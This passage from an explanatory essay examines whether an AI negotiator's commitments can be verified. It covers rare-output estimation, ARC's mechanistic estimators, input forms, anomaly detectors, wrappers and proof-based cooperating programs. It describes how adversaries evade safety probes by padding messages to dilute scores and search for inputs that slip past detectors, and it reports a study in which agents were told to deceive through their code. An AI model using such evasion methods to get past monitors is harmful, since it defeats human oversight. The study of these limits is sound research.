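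3. Combine every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial vectors.
4. Calculate what share of the artificial vectors would produce the rare output.

With 65,536 inputs, the method makes about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, enough to register an output that occurs once in a billion inputs. But it treats the two parts of each vector as independent, and uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. In Wu and Hilton's small models, it beat random sampling but did worse than searching for inputs that produce the output.

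Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the same models and kinds of input to show that this ranking depends on which errors matter most. The search methods often estimated zero for the rarest outputs because they found no examples. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu added a method that approaches the rare output in stages. If a tenth of the internal vectors pass the first stage, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on for seven stages, the estimate is one in ten million, although no single stage involves a rare event.

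When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. A customer who relies on the lamp shop's promise should prefer a method that overestimates, but the shop would rather publish an estimate of zero, which may mean only that a search failed.

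Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds on behaviour under arbitrary prompts. Some of the internal vectors that the staged method reaches may not correspond to any text. The reference frequencies are also uncertain. For an output that occurs once in a billion inputs, the reference figure comes from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, so its standard error is nearly half its size. Like Wu and Hilton's tests, these are limited to artificial inputs and single output tokens.

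### Reasoning from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do much better than sampling by using knowledge of how a network works. In a simple example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophic output requires three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three conditions' probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

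ARC's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that reasoning of this general kind can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, given a context $c$ and a random input $x$. The conjecture says that for every $\theta$ there is an explanation of the network's structure, no longer than some fixed multiple of the number of weights, from which an estimator $G$ can calculate the average output with an error of at most

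$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and the estimator may take about as long as those runs would.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is not to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that the average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator that knows nothing else about the network would answer $100/2^n$, where $2^n$ is the number of possible inputs. Such an estimator suits the seller's situation much better than an ordinary audit, because it gives the buyer no credit for inputs that nobody has examined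 or explained.

So far, ARC has such estimators mainly for networks with random weights, along with partial results for two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. A researcher at ARC says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in weights and using it to improve an estimate.

Even a complete solution might not satisfy the seller. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the explanation's accuracy. This is reasonable for a developer who produces the explanation while training the network, but the seller would have to trust the buyer that the explanation is accurate. ARC considers a version with checkable explanations. It would allow the estimator to run longer by a factor equal to the number of weights, which is 124 million for GPT-2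 small, and ARC doesn't expect that to be feasible.

The formula also limits the error only on average over random contexts, and ARC says that the questions must not be "adversarially selected". Every estimate needs a description of the inputs the network will receive. The researcher at ARC thinks it is safe to learn this description from samples because nothing has shaped nature to fool the network's developers, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so. But a seller who searches for exceptions chooses inputs to work against the network, and can send messages to which the description assigns almost no probability.

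Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to any input the model might meet. If all ten-token messages are equally likely, the estimate would again have to fall below the probability of a single message, about $10^{-47}$. Estimates based on structure could in principle be that small. Eight independent one-in-a-million conditions give $10^{-48}$, or an expected 0.1 exceptions among all the messages. But if the conditions are very slightly dependent and one message satisfies all eight, the true probability is $10^{-47}$. An estimate within a factor of ten would normally be excellent for such a rare event, but here it misses the exception that the seller needs.

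The structure that makes an estimate quick to compute can also make a search quick. Suppose ARC's three conditions depend on three separate parts of a message. Using the weights, the seller can test about a million versions of each part against its condition, then combine the parts that succeed. That takes about three million tries instead of $10^{18}$. This shortcut fails if the conditions all depend on the whole message in a complicated way.

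### Letting the network see only a form

The buyer could instead prevent the seller from sending unusual messages. Suppose the network never sees the seller's words, only a form with five fields:

- a price from $10,000 to $30,000, in steps of $100 (201 options)
- a closing date in one of the next 12 weeks
- one of five deposits
- whether the seller will make repairs (yes or no)
- whether the furniture is included (yes or no)

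There are $201\times12\times5\times2\times2=48{,}240$ possible forms. At a hundred runs a second, the auditors can try them all in about eight minutes. If the network refuses all 33,600 forms with a price above $16,000, the worst-case claim is true for this interface. The check doesn't require a circuit, a faithfulness score or an estimate, and the seller can repeat it at home.

ARC describes a similar computation with 100 yes-or-no inputs, whose result depends only on the first ten. Checking the 1,024 combinations of those ten is enough to establish what the computation does, but only after someone has shown that the other 90 inputs never matter. The form makes this step unnecessary, because the seller's other words never reach the network.

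The check is valid only if the network always gives the same reply to the same form and stores nothing between offers. If its reply also depends on the previous form, there are about 2.3 billion pairs to check, which would take nearly nine months at the same speed. Checking every sequence of three forms would take more than 35,000 years. The buyer therefore has to clear the network's memory after each offer, so its replies can no longer take into account that the seller has been making concessions.

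A seller can shift value into something the form doesn't mention. If the seller asks for $16,000 but removes a boiler that costs $1,500 to replace, the buyer in effect pays $17,500, although the network has passed every test. The buyer could add 20 yes-or-no fields for items such as boilers and curtains, but each field doubles the number of possible forms. With all 20, the check would take 16 years on one machine, or about six days on a thousand.

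The form also rules out trades that would benefit both sides. If the seller's piano is worth $800 to the buyer and $100 to the seller, but the form has no field for pianos, the two lose $700 in possible gains. Suppose free conversation would typically bring the buyer $300 from trades of this kind, while an exception would cost the buyer $1,000. The form is then better for the buyer only if the seller's chance of finding an exception is above 30%.

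Once somebody has checked every form, a table of 48,240 answers could replace the network. The network is still useful for choosing those answers, for example by ranking $15,500 with a late closing date against $15,900 with an early one.

### A fixed response to unfamiliar messages

A buyer who wants to keep accepting free text could add a detector for messages unlike those in the audit. When the detector flags a message, a fixed response replaces the network's reply, so a message that would make the network break its commitment helps the seller only if the detector misses it.

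But the seller can also set off the alarm deliberately, so the fixed response becomes another outcome the seller can choose. In the division of 100 units, where A's network demands 60, the effect depends on what the fixed response is.

| Response to an alarm | What B gets by sending nonsense | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 50 | B always sends nonsense, and the demand for 60 is worthless. |
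| Let A decide in person | About 50, as without a commitment | B always sends nonsense to reach A. |
| End without agreement | 0 | B avoids alarms, but each false alarm costs A 60 and B 40. |
| Make B a final offer of 40 | 40 | B gains nothing, and a false alarm costs nothing. |

Referring strange cases to a person undoes the commitment, even though it seems cautious. Schelling's buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house, so a seller who can get the network to refer the case to the buyer can get that price. Only the final offer of 40 protects A without punishing mistakes, and it works because A's demand is simple enough to state without a network.

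Many promises have no such response. If the lamp shop pays a refund after every alarm, customers with intact lamps will write nonsense to trigger one. If it refuses every refund after an alarm, the shop can cause alarms itself to avoid paying, perhaps by asking customers to describe the damage in an unusual format. No fixed response works here, because the right answer depends on whether the lamp is broken.

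The detector also has to work on messages that its designers did not foresee. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes that use the internal activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have another language model judge each request, because the activations already exist. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

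If a probe averages its scores over a whole message, a sender can hide suspicious text by making the message longer. Suppose the probe scores each token and raises an alarm if the average is above zero. A message with 50 suspicious tokens scoring 10 and 50 harmless ones scoring −1 has an average of 4.5. If the sender adds 9,900 more harmless tokens, the average falls to about −0.9 and the probe raises no alarm. The researchers therefore designed probes that use the highest score from a single token or a short stretch of text, because padding can't dilute that score.

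These probes handled long prompts better, and Google now uses such probes in Gemini. Sending a language model the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain reduced errors further, although the error bars are wide. But Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they mention recent work arguing that doing so may be impossible.

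The researchers' task was easier than the house buyer's in one respect, because they had examples of what the probe should catch, while the buyer wants to catch messages unlike any the auditors have seen. The researchers also chose their alarm thresholds mainly to avoid false alarms, since many legitimate programming requests resemble attacks. A buyer who cares more about missed exceptions would have to accept more false alarms, which is a serious problem if each one ends the negotiation.

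Separate software acts on the alarm, so the network can't ignore it the way the chess networks ignored their internal boards. But a seller who has the network and the detector can search privately for a message that gets past both.

A better detector would check whether the network reached its decision through the verified mechanism, even if the message looked ordinary. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. According to the researcher at ARC, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the group has mostly put it aside while it studies why networks perform well.

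### Devices and wrappers

The final offer of 40 doesn't need a network, which suggests keeping the whole commitment outside the network. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses automatic devices that are credible because they are simple enough for an outsider to understand. Its main example is a Soviet system that could launch a retaliatory nuclear strike based on sensor readings alone. The Soviet Union told almost no one about the system, which wasted most of its value as a deterrent.

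The essay warns that an intelligent agent can arrange the environment around a simple device. Nuclear forces have also come close to launching by mistake because of details such as unusual weather. A device that can't distinguish a missile from unusual weather will carry out its commitment in the wrong situation, and nobody can reason with it. The essay concludes that such devices suit destructive threats better than complex trades, whose terms they usually can't represent.

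The house buyer's equivalent is a wrapper, a short program between the network and the outside world. It might block any acceptance above $16,000, much as the software in the negotiation experiments stopped sellers from going below their cost. Anyone can check a rule like this in a few seconds, and it holds whatever the network does, as long as the program receives the correct price.

If the network has to extract the price from a conversation, the seller can try to make it extract the wrong one. The buyer could limit the damage by letting the network spend only from an account containing $16,000. The seller may still talk the network into agreeing to $17,000, but the account can't pay that much. The seller might then ask for the buyer's car or a later payment as well, so the wrapper has to limit what else the network can agree to. The buyer must also be unable to add money to the account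 or switch the wrapper off, because otherwise the seller will wait for the buyer to do so.

### A program that cooperates only on proof

A wrapper with a price limit makes an unconditional commitment. Readable code can also express conditional ones, such as cooperating only with those who will cooperate in return. Tennenholtz's copy-matching program does this, but it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

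DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is more tolerant. It receives the other player's program and searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can defect while DupocBot cooperates.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other. They nevertheless cooperate if they can search long enough proofs, as Critch, Dennis and Russell showed. Let $S$ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. Leaving out the limits on proof length, the argument is this:

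1. If a proof of $S$ exists, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so $S$ is true.
2. DupocBot's logic can prove step 1 from the program's code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
4. A proof of $S$ therefore exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

Unlike copy-matching, this doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text.

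Duclaux and colleagues checked this result by computer in November 2026 and settled an open question about CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other player will defect. CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions swapped. In the logic they use, swapping the actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so when the two programs meet, either both proof searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that CupodBot would cooperate, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default, CupodBot cooperates by default, and CupodBot gets the worst possible payoff. A bargainer who trusts any network in which no exception has been found is in a similar position to CupodBot.

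Requiring proof can also prevent mutual cooperation. One of the test programs searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because the search fails, but nobody knows whether DupocBot can prove within the same length limit that the search fails. If it can't, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

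DupocBot would often treat neural networks the same way. If a network's only input were DupocBot's code, running it once would show what it does. But if the network also reads messages that someone else can choose, DupocBot needs a proof that covers every possible message. Without one it will defect, even if the network would keep its commitment on every input. So a DupocBot acting for the seller would usually reject the buyer's network, however good its audit.

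### Knowing the other program only in part

Since full proofs are so demanding, Duclaux and colleagues also adapted DupocBot to their model of partial transparency, in which a program has only a belief about its opponent. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents that it can prove would cooperate with it if they knew exactly what it was, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen caution threshold. For example, with a threshold of 80%, DupocBot cooperates if it assigns 80% to a cooperative program and 20% to one that always defects. It loses if the opponent turns out to be the defector, so this version can be exploited.

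Eight short programs played the prisoner's dilemma in a test that measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removed. When the programs' behaviour provided the information and the caution level was 0.8, every equilibrium at 47% transparency led to mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it as more successful programs became more common. At a caution level of 0.5, 14% transparency was enough, while a level of 1 required complete transparency.

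The exact thresholds depend on these eight programs and on the answer to the open question about failed searches. If those searches are provable within the limit, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. But the results show that a bargain may not need certainty if both sides can tolerate some risk. In the house sale, an audit that ruled out half of the seller's doubts might be worthless to a cautious seller but enough for a bolder one.

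The paper also proves that inspection achieves nothing if nobody randomizes and each player can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes any action they like. The equilibrium outcomes are then exactly those of the original game without programs, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Black-box testing can allow such replacements, because if the other side sees only how a program behaves on test inputs, the program's owner can change what it does on all other inputs without anyone noticing. Testing can discourage this only if the program can't distinguish real inputs from tests.

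The house seller has a copy of the weights and so would notice a swap, but a seller who can't interpret the weights learns little more from them than from testing.

### Reading code instead of weights

Language models can now write and read programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, argue that such code lets others inspect, test and sometimes verify an agent's whole strategy. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

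Models misread about one short program in eight, although newer models would probably do better. A bargaining partner can reduce the risk by running the code. In this test, a single run would have been enough for any program that didn't use randomness.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents to use deception where it helped, including through the appearance or logic of their code. These agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score substantially better than their opponents. This result is mildly encouraging for commitments in code, although each program governed only one ten-round game before the agents could rewrite it.

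### The network still has to read the situation

When code makes the final decision, a network may still have to tell it what is happening. Let $r(x)$ be the facts that the network extracts from message $x$, and let $g$ be the rule in the code. The commitment then holds if

$$g(r(x))\in A(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in R$$

where $A(x)$ is again the set of actions that the commitment allows and $R$ the set of reachable situations. Anyone can check $g$, but $r$ is a neural network that receives free text, so it can have exceptions of its own.

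This arrangement still removes many of the seller's options. A story about a medical emergency no longer helps the seller unless it changes the price the network reports. Auditors can also judge more easily whether the network has read a price correctly than whether it has negotiated well.

In the house sale, the buyer can go further by separating conversation from agreement. The seller and the network may discuss anything, but nothing binds the buyer until the seller signs a form that lists the price and everything else the buyer owes. The code checks that form directly. If the network misunderstands "seventeen grand" and the form lists $16,000, the seller can refuse to sign but can't collect the other $1,000. The form must also describe what the buyer will receive, because otherwise the seller could remove something like the boiler.

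The lamp shop can't protect its promise this way, because a signed form doesn't show whether a lamp is broken. Its code can guarantee a refund whenever the damage field is set to "yes", but a network still has to fill in that field from the customer's photograph.
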